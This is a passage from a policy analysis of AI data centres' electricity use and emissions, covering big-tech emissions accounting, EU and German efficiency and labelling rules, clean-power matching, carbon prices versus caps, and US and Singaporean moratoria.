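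Brandt presents the fall in operational emissions as proof that Google can grow without emitting more. But its data centres' electricity use grew while the carbon-free share stayed flat, so they used more fossil power. If the 65% average weights each site by its electricity use, they used about 10 TWh from fossil plants in 2024 and nearly 15 TWh in 2025, a rise of over 40%. Reported emissions fell because contracts for power generated at other hours or in other places more than cancelled that increase in Google's emissions accounting.

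According to Ernst & Young, Google's purchased electricity caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method, which takes clean-power contracts into account. Counting these contracts reduced the total by 93% in North America but by only 16% in the Asia-Pacific region.

News reports give different figures for Google's emissions in the same year, mostly because they count different things. Emissions from purchased electricity fell 3% from 2024, while operational emissions, which also include fuel that Google burns itself, fell 2%. Axios first printed 2% for electricity and later corrected it. Axios and Trellis both report that total emissions rose 18%. That figure refers to the "ambition-based" footprint that Google uses to track its climate goals, which excludes part of the supply chain. The footprint is about 14 million tonnes,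 with about 3 million from operations and 11 million from the supply chain. The 2% fall in operational emissions and a 25% rise in supply-chain emissions combine to give the 18% increase.

Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, puts Google's rise at 16%. That could be the rise in Google's full inventory, or a confusion with Amazon, whose emissions did rise by 16%. Three totals for 2025 are all correct on their own terms:

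| What Google counts | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Ambition-based footprint, with clean-power contracts | About 14 |
| Full inventory, with clean-power contracts | 18.8 |
| Full inventory, with electricity at local grid averages | 31.2 |

Brandt also writes that the ambition-based footprint would have been five times larger without efficient hardware, efficient software and clean-power purchases. The comparison assumes that Google would have done the same amount of computing on much less efficient machines. Google would probably have done less computing because that would have cost far more, so the saving is an upper estimate.

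### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The other three companies report a similar pattern. The last column of this table shows how much contracts and certificates reduce the reported total, which is the difference between the two accounting methods.

| Company | Reported emissions (million tonnes) | Change in a year | Removed by contracts (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 14 | +18% | 12.3 |
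| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | 20.3 | +25% | 9.3 |
| Amazon | 80.9 | +16% | 18.1 |
| Meta | 11.9 | +45% | 9.8 |

Contracts and certificates cut the four companies' reported emissions by about 50 million tonnes a year. The actual saving depends on how many of the plants were built because of these purchases and what other power those plants replace.

Microsoft's electricity use rose from 29.8 to 37.0 TWh. Its total reported emissions rose by 25%, but would have risen by only about 10% if its reported emissions from electricity had stayed level. They jumped because Microsoft dropped the certificates, which raised its reported emissions but brought its accounts closer to what its spending achieves. Most of the new reported emissions were in Asia. In North America, where it has many long contracts, Microsoft reports only about 1,200 tonnes from purchased electricity, compared with 6.3 million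 tonnes when calculated from local grid averages. Microsoft also publishes a second total of 21.1 million tonnes, which does not include deductions for purchases such as sustainable-fuel certificates.

Amazon is harder to compare because its total includes a worldwide delivery business. It reports that emissions from purchased electricity grew by 34% in 2025 but make up only 5% of its footprint. That share reflects its clean-power contracts, which only the market-based method counts. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Amazon puts purchased electricity at 3.7 million tonnes on the market-based method and 21.8 million on the location-based one. Amazon has invested in 712 carbon-free projects totalling 42 GW, many of them not yet running. Its sustainability chief expects the footprint to keep rising for years (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not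 a one-year story,' CSO says*).

Clancy (2026), in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, reports that Meta is the first of the four companies to reconsider its net-zero deadline, which was 2030. Its executives blame the pace of AI's expansion and long waits for permits and grid connections. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have kept their long-term pledges, but Amazon has added a 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per unit).

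Meta also provides the clearest case of clean contracts and new fossil plants growing together. Harder reports that the utility Entergy plans seven gas units in Louisiana, totalling more than 5,200 MW, to serve Meta's data centres. If they ran at 60% of capacity, they would emit roughly 10 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as Meta's whole reported footprint in 2025. Annual matching would let Meta cancel those emissions on paper with certificates from wind and solar farms elsewhere in the country, but hourly matching on the same grid would not.

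### Emissions from making chips and buildings

Even a data centre that runs on clean power every hour has embodied emissions from the production of its chips, servers, steel and concrete. The operator's contracts cover electricity for its own sites, not for the factories that made the equipment, many of which are in Asia on grids that burn a lot of coal and gas. Brandt attributes part of the 25% rise in Google's supply-chain emissions to these grids, where scarce land, high construction costs and regulation hold back clean power.

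Companies report most embodied emissions under "capital goods", which covers buildings and equipment. At Microsoft, emissions from capital goods rose from 6.3 to 9.0 million tonnes in a year, or 44%, and at Meta they rose by 58%. Google's capital goods account for about 9 million tonnes, more than three times its market-based emissions from electricity. Embodied emissions look dominant partly because clean-power contracts remove most electricity emissions from market-based accounts. Calculated from local grid averages, Google's electricity emissions were about 15 million tonnes, well above those from its capital goods.

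Standard accounting assigns all the emissions from making a server to the year of purchase instead of spreading them over the years it is used, so embodied emissions look especially high during a building boom. This may help explain why capital goods made up about 29% of Google's total emissions when its electricity is counted at local grid averages, while Wright and colleagues cite estimates of about 10% for data centres. If companies stopped building, embodied emissions would fall quickly, but emissions from electricity would continue for as long as the servers ran.

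The estimates are also rough. Only about 7% of Alphabet's figure for capital goods rests on data from suppliers, according to Ernst & Young. The rest comes from models of typical components and from the amount of money spent.

Companies can ask their suppliers to buy clean power. Amazon offers its suppliers help with PPAs, and by the end of 2025, 62% of its largest suppliers had credible plans to cut emissions. But a chip factory in Taiwan that signs a PPA faces the same shortage of local wind and sun as Google's data centre there. Cleaner building materials have made only a small difference so far. Amazon used them in 61 projects in 2025 and avoided 195,000 tonnes of emissions, about 0.2% of its footprint, while its supply-chain emissions rose by 20%.

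## Rules on disclosure, efficiency and clean supply

In most countries, companies decide for themselves how to match their electricity use with clean power and what to tell the public about it. European governments have begun to regulate some of this. Operators there must report what they use, and some must also reach a minimum efficiency or buy clean electricity. None of these rules limits total consumption, so an operator can double its use and still comply.

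### What planners need to know

The big technology companies publish yearly totals for electricity and emissions, but not how that electricity divides among research, training, chatbots, agents, video and advertising. They seldom say what a planned site will be used for, so outsiders have to use chip sales and press reports to infer the purpose of the capacity on order.

Grid planners need this breakdown because some work is much easier to supply than other work. Suppose a developer asks a utility for 500 MW. A training site could go to a windy region far from its users and pause on the few evenings a year when power is scarcest. A chatbot site has to run whenever people use it, including on those evenings. If the site replaces older buildings, it might add much less than 500 MW to the region's demand. A planner who cannot tell these cases apart will probably prepare for the most demanding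 one, which could mean building a gas plant that runs for decades. A public list of planned sites, with their owners and purposes, would also reveal projects that developers have proposed to several utilities at once.

### Reporting and labels in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report each year on every data centre with at least 500 kW of computing equipment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies what they must report, including PUE, water use, the share of waste heat reused and the share of electricity from renewable sources. The European Commission publishes the results only in combined form.

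*EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) reports that only half of the roughly 770 data centres required to report in 2026 did so, according to a Commission official who spoke to reporters. The database still covers most of the electricity if the missing sites are mostly small server rooms, but it could miss most of it if they include large cloud sites.

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme built on the same data. Parliament and the Council of member states had two months to object, as The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) explains. The scheme gives each site a public label like the one on a refrigerator. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes two ratings, each from A to G, for PUE and for water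 use per kWh of computing. The label also shows where the site's energy comes from, whether it can reduce its demand when the grid is short of power, and whether it is ready to reuse its heat. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Public buyers and lenders may use them to choose between data centres, and the EU intends to use them in a planned law on cloud computing and AI.

An A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and a G means a PUE above 1.90. At the world averages for 2025, a hyperscale site (1.13) would get an A and a firm's own server room (1.89) would get an F. The grades don't depend on size, so a gigawatt campus would get the same A as a small site with equally good cooling.

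The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to record each model's energy consumption, or to estimate it from the computing used if they don't know it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers only have to show these records to the authorities on request, and most open models are exempt. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers record the energy used in training, but for inference they record only a benchmark of the computation needed, so nobody has to record how much electricity a model uses once it is in service.

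EU law therefore requires separate data on data centres and AI models, without linking the models to the centres where they run. Even full compliance would not show how much electricity goes to agents or video.

Kunkel and colleagues want the climate data that companies report to be public, and want companies to report indirect emissions, including those from the ways customers use AI. The second request is much harder to meet because a company that sells access to a model often does not know how customers use it. Schön and colleagues want independent checks to replace self-reporting. Linklaters notes that a review of the rating scheme, due by the end of 2028, will consider auditing some of the data.

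### Trade secrets

Operators object that detailed figures would help their competitors. The law firm DLA Piper writes that the existing EU reports have caused confidentiality problems. The worry is reasonable, because anyone who knows a site's power draw and chip type can estimate how many chips it holds, and so how much computing power its owner has. The Commission's answer is to publish indicators that respect trade secrets. The March draft of the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), had to amend an existing confidentiality clause to allow labels for single sites to be published.

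Companies could report their energy use by type of work in confidence to a statistics office, which would publish only industry totals. But if two companies use most of the electricity, each can subtract its own figure and make a good estimate of the other's. Publishing a year late would reduce the harm, since the figures would no longer cover the newest models and chips. Year-old figures would be less useful to planners, but still much better than none. Plans for new sites are harder to protect this way because a utility has to know about them in advance.

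### What limits on PUE can save

The Commission is also preparing minimum standards. According to Mereu, the proposals under consultation would require existing data centres to reach a PUE below 1.5 by 2030. New ones would need a design value below 1.3 and a measured value below 1.4 within three years of operation. The consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the law before the standards became binding.

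Limits like these would mostly affect older and smaller sites, because the hyperscale sites that do most AI work already meet them. Cutting the PUE of a server room from 1.89 to 1.5 saves a fifth of its electricity. Bringing the worldwide average for firms' own server rooms down to 1.5 would save about 23 TWh a year, roughly the amount by which data-centre demand grows in three months.

The Commission's March draft estimates that Europe's data centres have an average PUE of 1.6, and that present technology could lower it to about 1.2 at best. EU data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, and the IEA expects them to use 114 TWh in 2030. Even if that forecast assumed no improvement in PUE and every site reached 1.2, they would use about 86 TWh in 2030, a quarter more than in 2024.

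Most of the electricity saved by better cooling should stay saved, because the savings lead to little extra computing except at sites that have filled their grid connections. A power usage effectiveness (PUE) standard can therefore cut total electricity use where connections are plentiful. In a crowded area such as Dublin, it would mainly allow more computing from the same supply.

PUE also doesn't measure how efficient the servers are. At a hypothetical site, the computers use 100 GWh a year and cooling and other overhead use 40, half of it fixed, which gives a PUE of 1.40. If the owner installs servers that do the same work with half the electricity, the computers use 50 GWh and the overhead falls to 30. The site now uses 80 GWh instead of 140, a cut of 43%, but its PUE has risen to 1.60, so it would fail a limit of 1.5 that it met before the improvement. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED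 delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), from a research group that serves data-centre operators, criticises the EU label for not addressing the efficiency of computing equipment. The 2028 review may add indicators for it.

CCIA's *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), a statement from a trade association of technology companies, also argues that applying the same thresholds to data centres in southern Spain and Finland is unfair to the Spanish ones. It adds that improving a water grade may increase electricity use, because evaporating water to remove heat often takes less electricity than running a chiller.

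The complaint about water is fair for a single overall grade, but the label shows water and energy separately, so a buyer in a dry region can give water more weight. Whether the complaint about climate is fair depends on what the label is for. If heat pushes two Spanish sites into the same class, the label does little to help someone choose between them. But for someone deciding where in Europe to build, the label should show the extra electricity that a hot climate requires.

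### Germany's Energy Efficiency Act

Germany set binding limits before the EU proposed any. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Act requires existing data centres to reach an average PUE of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030. Those that open from July 2026 have two years to reach 1.2 and must also reuse a share of their waste heat. According to Greenpeace, that share starts at 10% and rises to 15% in 2027 and 20% in 2028.

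The government is now loosening these rules. In April 2026 the economy ministry proposed raising the PUE limits for existing sites to 1.6 and 1.4, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A site with a PUE of 1.4 uses about 8% more electricity than one at 1.3 for the same computing load. On 24 June the cabinet approved a bill with higher PUE limits, later deadlines and a higher size threshold (Langer, 2026, *EnefG Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules*). The first limits were not due to apply until 2027, so nobody can measure what the original Act would have achieved.

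Much of the dispute concerned how to measure PUE. The April draft judged new buildings on their design PUE instead of their measured PUE. Suppose a building has 10 MW of fixed overhead, plus 1 MW for every 10 MW its computers draw. When the computers draw 100 MW, as designed, the PUE is 1.2. In its first year, with only 30 MW of computers installed, the overhead is 13 MW and the PUE is 1.43. Using the design value protects an operator whose tenants arrive slowly, but it also hides poor operation and oversized cooling.

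AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, and the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, asked the ministry to keep measured values. The cabinet bill still uses the annual average, which Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* describes as a practical problem for many operators. The industry association Bitkom complained that negotiations between ministries had worsened the efficiency rules, and that PUE alone leaves out how busy the servers are and how reliable they must be. The EU's idea of one limit for the design and a slightly looser one after three years of operation looks like a sensible compromise.

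The April draft also dropped the duty to tell customers each year how much energy their computing used. The Öko-Institut objected that customers need the figure for their own sustainability reports and can use it to compare providers. A firm that rents AI servers may get no other measurement of the energy it uses, and providing the figure costs much less than rebuilding a cooling system.

### Waste heat

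Waste-heat rules save fuel when a town's heating network takes heat that a data centre would otherwise release into the air, but they do not reduce the data centre's electricity use. The Commission estimates that reusing half of the heat from Europe's data centres would meet the heating needs of about 4 million households. On the 2024 figures, that is about 8.5 MWh per household.

Reusing waste heat is easier for a 5 MW site in a city than for a large AI campus. A 1 GW site running at 75% releases about 6.6 TWh of heat a year, and a 20% quota would require buyers for 1.3 TWh, enough for about 155,000 homes. Homes need most of their heat in winter, so the site would have to serve even more of them or store heat for months. The heat is also lukewarm, so networks usually need heat pumps to raise its temperature. Bitkom says that operators will supply the heat at cost but often cannot find anyone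 to take it. The German Act already makes exceptions when a local network declines an offer. The July draft of the EU scheme instead lets operators deduct the electricity for those heat pumps when they calculate PUE.

### Energy labels for models

Energy labels on models could lead to savings that building rules miss. The AI Energy Score, which Luccioni and several partners launched in 2025, gives models one to five stars according to the energy they use on a standard set of requests. Each model is compared only with others that do the same task, so a five-star video generator can use hundreds of times as much energy as a one-star text model. The scheme is voluntary, and developers of closed models have to run the test themselves.

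If buyers followed such labels, more work would go to smaller and cheaper models. Smaller models save chips as well as electricity, so the price falls further than with better cooling and the rebound is larger. In the short-run price studies, the rebound is below 100%, so total electricity use would probably still be lower than without the labels. Over several years the saving is less certain.

A legal maximum on energy use would be much harder to write. Limiting energy per token would not stop models from using more energy by writing longer answers, and limiting energy per answer would penalise a reasoning model that solves a problem a small model gets wrong. Energy per successful task is a better measure, but regulators would need agreed tests for thousands of kinds of work, and the tests would soon go out of date.

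### Clean power as a legal duty

Since 2024, Germany's Act has also required data centres to cover half of their electricity use with renewable power, and the share rises to 100% from 2027. Operators can match renewable power to their use over the whole year, and the power need not be delivered to the site. The EU consultation includes a 100% renewable requirement for 2030. The solar-powered site in the earlier example, which relied on other plants for 60% of its electricity, could meet both requirements.

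Certificates make this cheap. If a certificate costs €1 per MWh, a site drawing a constant 100 MW could cover a year's consumption for about €900,000, while its electricity would cost well over €100 million at average European industrial prices. Developers are unlikely to build a wind farm because of a payment that small.

The Commission's March draft of the label counted certificates only from the data centre's own bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale power price. The July draft accepts them from any connected zone and any time of the year. According to CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese trade site summarising a *Financial Times* story, the change followed pressure from operators and technology companies, which argued that the stricter rule would raise their costs. The July draft also includes a stricter measure for power from new plants that generate at the time of use, but the label shows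 it separately. A standard for 2030 could use that measure instead, which would have far more effect on what companies build.

The Irish rule is stronger. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, decided that new data centres must match at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity generated in the country. They have up to six years after connecting to comply. A site drawing a steady 100 MW would need about 700,000 MWh of renewable electricity a year, or the output of 270 MW of new wind turbines running at 30% of capacity. The rule makes additionality a legal requirement and keeps the new plants on the same grid as the servers. But a data centre's demand can grow faster than its renewable supply during those six years, and because matching is yearly, other plants must still supply it in windless weeks. The rule covers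 only new connections and is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol

Most companies calculate their emissions with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards run by two non-profit organisations. It is voluntary, but several disclosure laws rely on it. Its rules for purchased electricity let a company use certificates from any hour of the year and, in the United States, from anywhere in the country.

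In October 2025 the Protocol proposed that certificates count only if the power was generated in the same hour the company used it and on a grid that could deliver it. Small users would be exempt, companies without hourly meters could use estimated profiles, and contracts signed under the old rules might still count for some time. Comments closed in January 2026, and the Protocol planned to publish a final version in 2027.

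The change could greatly alter the companies' emissions accounts. Google's data centres used nearly 15 TWh of fossil power in 2025. Even if all of it had come from gas plants, that would have released about 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, twice what Google reported for purchased electricity under the present rules. An exemption for old contracts would keep much of that difference out of the accounts for years.

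Amazon and Meta belong to a group that prefers to count the emissions a purchase avoids, wherever the plant is. They argue that companies should be free to buy power where it cuts the most carbon, and that strict matching would make clean power harder to buy and discourage smaller companies from buying any. Buying clean power on the dirtiest grids does cut more carbon, which is a reason to spend money there, but hourly matching concerns what a company may subtract from the emissions of its own electricity. A company could report both figures, and the Protocol has been consulting on a separate method for avoided emissions. Avoided emissions are also much harder to audit than a meter reading, because they depend on a guess about what would have happened without the purchase.

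The risk to smaller buyers is more serious. If a factory that now signs a yearly contract stopped buying clean power because hourly matching was too complicated, the grid could lose a wind farm. The exemption for small users addresses this risk well, and large AI companies would not qualify for it.

### Cost, relocation and delay

CCIA warns that the EU rating scheme will push investment out of Europe. Bitkom (2026) makes a similar argument about Germany, saying that most of the Act's data-centre rules go beyond what EU law requires. If a rule moved a data centre from the EU to the United States, emissions would probably rise, because the American grid relies more on coal and gas. Kunkel and colleagues suggest a border charge based on the carbon footprint of hardware and digital services. This would remove part of the incentive to move, but the charge would be difficult to calculate for a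 service like a chatbot.

Clean-supply rules are unlikely to drive away many AI sites through cost alone. If they added $20 to every MWh, a 1 GW site would pay about $130 million more a year, a little over 1% of its yearly cost including chips. Delay would matter more, because a company that has ordered $40 billion of equipment may well go elsewhere to open a year sooner. Requiring a wind farm to be running before the servers start could therefore drive projects away. Ireland's six-year allowance avoids that problem but leads to several years of extra fossil generation. So far, investors do not seem to expect many projects to leave the EU. The Irish Times (2026) reports that EU data-centre capacity should grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030.

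In a joint statement published by the German internet association eco, industry groups ask the Commission to stop work on minimum standards until it has verified data from several yearly reporting rounds. With only half of the sites reporting, that could take until the end of the decade, and by then operators will have chosen the cooling design for most of the new capacity. The Commission's timetable gives the groups a better argument, since the proposal is due well before the supporting study ends. That study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months.

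## Charges, caps and limits on connection

Rules on efficiency and clean power do not limit how much electricity operators use. To hold down total use, a government can charge for environmental damage, cap energy use or emissions, or limit how much power new sites may draw from the grid. Governments have hardly tried charges or caps aimed at AI. Limits on connections and building permits spread quickly in 2026, mainly because people worried about bills, water and strained grids.

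### One efficiency gain under a charge and under a cap

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, so it raises the cost of power from coal and gas relative to wind. An electricity tax is a charge on each kilowatt-hour, whatever the source. Under a cap, the government fixes the total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets the price adjust. Companies must hold enough permits to cover their use.

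In the earlier rebound example with a price elasticity of 1.5, an improvement halves the computing and the cost of each task, customers run 2.83 times as many tasks, and energy use rises by 41%. To keep energy use from rising, a charge must keep the number of tasks from more than doubling. Demand doubles when the price falls to 2^(−1/1.5), or 0.63, of the old price. The cost has fallen to 0.5 of the old price, so the charge must add 0.13, which is 26% of the new cost.

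Capping energy use at its old level also allows AI use to double. Customers want more computing than the permits cover, so they bid the price up to the same 0.63. The main difference is who collects the extra 0.13. The government collects it through a charge or a permit auction, while companies keep it if they receive permits free.

The two measures come apart when the government misjudges how customers will respond:

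| Actual elasticity | Energy use with no limit | Energy use with a 26% charge | Price increase caused by a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.00 | × 0.79 | None |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 1.00 | 26% |
| 2 | × 2.00 | × 1.26 | 41% |

The 26% charge overshoots if the elasticity is 1 and falls short if it is 2. The cap keeps energy use constant in every row, but customers may pay much more than the government expected.

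Short-run estimates of elasticity for the whole AI market are probably below 1, which would mean that rebound alone does not raise energy use. But AI use also grows for other reasons. If demand would have doubled at an unchanged price while computing per task halved, a charge would have to cancel the entire price cut to hold energy use level, whatever the elasticity. If this happened again the next year, the charge would have to rise again.

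### What an ordinary carbon price would change

A charge on electricity has to be very high to affect how much AI people use, because electricity is a small part of AI's cost. If electricity is 5% of the cost of a task, a charge must be more than five times the electricity price to raise that cost by 26%. With electricity at 8 cents per kWh, the charge would be about 42 cents per kWh. For a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, this equals a carbon price of about $1,000 a tonne.

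A carbon price of $100 a tonne would add $40 to each MWh of gas power. The data centre's electricity would cost 50% more, but its AI services would cost only 2.5% more. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers would cut their use by less than 4%. The $40 would also give wind, solar and nuclear plants a large advantage over gas. A carbon price would therefore reduce AI's emissions mostly by changing which power stations companies build and run.

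### The case for capping the total

Wiesner and colleagues recommend both caps and taxes, citing a 2010 article by the ecological economist Blake Alcott. Environmentalists often describe humanity's impact as population × consumption per person × impact per unit of consumption. Alcott argued that these factors affect one another. Better technology leads to a rebound in consumption, and when some people choose to consume less, prices fall and others buy more. A policy that reduces one factor therefore cannot guarantee a lower total, so he wanted governments to limit the impact itself. For AI, this would mean limiting total energy use instead of energy per task.

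For AI, Wiesner and colleagues suggest capping the energy available to data centres or setting "compute budgets" for people and institutions. They would also give AI systems that train and test themselves a fixed energy or carbon budget, enforced by the software through which those systems get computing power. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, the ByteDance chip designer Wei Wang also supports carbon taxes and absolute energy limits, and wants companies to charge their own departments for carbon.

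A cap guarantees the result only for the users it covers, and only if the government enforces it. A cap on data centres would be fairly easy to enforce because inspectors could read the electricity meter. A cap on AI alone would be harder to enforce, since companies do not publish how much of a site's electricity goes to AI. The government would also have to choose a level for the cap, and Alcott's argument gives no basis for choosing one.

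A cap on energy use treats a kilowatt-hour from wind the same as one from coal, so it gives operators no reason to buy clean power. A cap on emissions lets operators grow if they find clean power, but that might leave less of it for heat pumps and electric cars.

### What a cap could cost

A cap prevents some useful tasks. In the worked comparison, it prevents 0.83 of a task for every task customers ran before the improvement. None of the prevented tasks was worth more than 26% above its cost, because customers who valued them more would have outbid others for the permits. The lost value is about 5% of customers' original spending. If electricity costs 8 cents per kWh and makes up 5% of that spending, customers lose about $80 of value and save 0.41 MWh for each MWh they originally used. On a grid where gas plants supply the extra power, the cap costs nearly $500 per tonne of carbon dioxide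 avoided.

Clean power would usually be much cheaper. If it cost $20 more per MWh than gas, replacing gas would cost $50 a tonne. This comparison favours clean-supply rules over caps wherever companies can get new clean power, but much less so on a crowded grid, where a wind farm or power line can't be built by next year at any price. The $500 figure also leaves out benefits that customers do not pay for, such as a medical discovery that helps everyone, and it assumes that permits go to the highest bidders.

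Some economists think a single carbon price for the whole economy makes limits on AI unnecessary. The EU comes closest to having one. Since 2005 it has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry, which must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. A new data centre in the EU raises the price of allowances, which leads other companies to make offsetting cuts in their emissions. While that cap holds, a separate limit on AI would mostly free allowances for other companies to use. The United States has no national carbon price, and gas is likely to meet much of its growth in electricity demand, so the argument is far weaker there.

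National rivalry is a harder obstacle to caps. Wiesner and colleagues themselves warn that an AI arms race could lead companies and countries to put computing power ahead of sustainability. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up reviews of data-centre projects that add more than 100 MW of demand. In August 2026 he wrote that communities opposing such projects would "end up being backwards and poor" (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). A government that thinks its security depends on AI is unlikely to accept a cap unless its rivals do. Inspectors could check a shared cap more easily than most agreements, because large AI sites and their power lines are visible from space, but the countries would still have to agree on how much each is allowed.

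Without an agreement between countries, a cap in one may just move data centres to another. This is especially likely while AI chips are scarce. If manufacturers can sell every chip they make, a chip that can't be used in one country will soon be running in another. A local cap would reduce the worldwide total only if sites and grid connections ran short everywhere.

### Singapore and Alberta

Singapore has limited data centres for longer than almost anywhere else. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, when they used about 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in 2022 but has since controlled growth through allocation rounds, in which companies compete for a fixed amount of capacity. In 2023 it gave 80 MW to four operators, and in December 2025 it invited proposals for at least 200 MW more. The IEA cites Singapore as an example of how a temporary cap can protect reliability where a grid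 is very constrained.

Many developers built instead in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Singapore gets nearly all its electricity from gas, while Malaysia also burns a lot of coal. If a 100 MW site moved from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh to one that emits 0.7, its emissions would rise by about 260,000 tonnes a year. Some of these sites would have gone to Johor anyway, since land there is cheaper. The limit has worked well for Singapore's grid, but it may have raised emissions across the region.

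In June 2025 the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, limited new connections for large customers to 1,200 MW until 2028, after developers had asked for more than 16,000 MW. Data centres using 75% of that capacity would consume about 8 TWh a year. The limit covers only power from the grid, and the province encourages developers to generate their own. That usually means burning gas, so emissions could keep rising even if grid connections stay within the limit.

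### Texas and New York

Before pausing its connection queue, Texas tried to manage it through Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that applies to new customers of 75 MW or more. These customers must help pay for connection studies, disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state, and be ready to cut their demand in a grid emergency. Requests still grew from over 230 GW in January 2026 to an estimated 474 GW in August, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). The August figure is more than five times the state's record demand.

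On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals and ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects, about a tenth of the requests, and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large projects are at risk of delay and that many others fall outside the order.

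In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Rains (2026) reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that regulators were reviewing permits again by 18 November. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that the grid operator expected to finish the audit by December. The audit could remove speculative requests and make planning easier, but it does not limit how much Texas will eventually connect.

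New York imposed the first statewide data-centre moratorium in the United States on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state from issuing certain environmental permits to new or expanded data centres that can use 50 MW or more, unless their applications were already complete. Nearly 12 GW of data-centre projects were waiting to connect in May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*. The governor expects the pause to last up to a year, but the order has no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It ends when the state completes a study of effects on the grid, water and air.

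The state's utility regulator will consider making data centres pay for new clean generation dedicated to their own use and contribute to an insurance fund against projects that are never built, according to the governor's press release, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. If the regulator adopts these requirements, the moratorium would lead to a clean-supply rule instead of a lasting limit. Facilities Dive reports that in June the legislature passed a broader bill that would also affect existing data centres, but that Hochul had not signed it by mid-July. Other governors and state lawmakers have been wary of following New York, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

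### Local moratoria and blocked projects

American towns and counties have been much less hesitant. Hunter reports that researchers at the DIGS lab, affiliated with the University of Virginia, had found more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states by early November 2026. They usually last a year, and local governments have extended at least 25. Loudoun County in Virginia, part of the world's best-known data-centre cluster, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD. In the November elections, voters approved 33 of 34 measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them. Days later, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

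These votes have had little effect on how much gets built. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an October audit by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. The audit found that only 2.3 GW of the roughly 21 GW of data centres planned in areas with moratoria was likely to face delay, excluding the Texas permit pause. Developers expect to open 38 GW in 2027. Most moratoria do not apply to the planned site, cover a permit the project does not need, or expire before they would affect it. Several towns passed them with no project in prospect, to gain time to write rules.

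Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. It also reports that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. The count covers lawsuits, protests and refused permits as well as moratoria, and it combines cancelled projects with delayed ones. At $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt including chips, $130 billion represents about 3 GW, though the capacity would be several times larger if the announced values leave out the chips. Developers who lose one site can try the next county, so opposition probably reduces national capacity by much less than local capacity.

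Residents mostly object to higher bills, water use and noise. Moratoria may protect them from these, but a town that turns away a data centre has little control over how that centre is powered elsewhere.

### Making large users pay for the grid

Utilities can also charge data centres more for the grid they use. Suppose a 500 MW site needs $300 million of new lines and substations. Under a "shallow" connection charge, the developer pays only for its own link to the grid, say $40 million. All customers pay the remaining $260 million through their bills, which is $260 per household if a million households share it. Under a "deep" charge, the developer pays the full $300 million.

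The developer may also reserve 500 MW and use only 200 MW for years, because operators install servers in stages. Virginia has approved a rate class, starting in January 2027, for customers above 25 MW that use power steadily. These customers will face minimum charges, exit fees and long commitments, so the utility can recover its costs even if they use less power than planned or leave early.

Data centres could raise electricity bills, but the risk varies by place. On the PJM grid, which serves Virginia, the payments power plants receive for promising to be available reached their legal ceiling in successive auctions. The grid's independent monitor named forecast data-centre demand as a key cause. Yet the IEA found no clear link between growth in demand and retail prices across American states from 2019 to 2024. Where the grid has spare capacity, extra demand can lower prices because more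 customers share the fixed costs.

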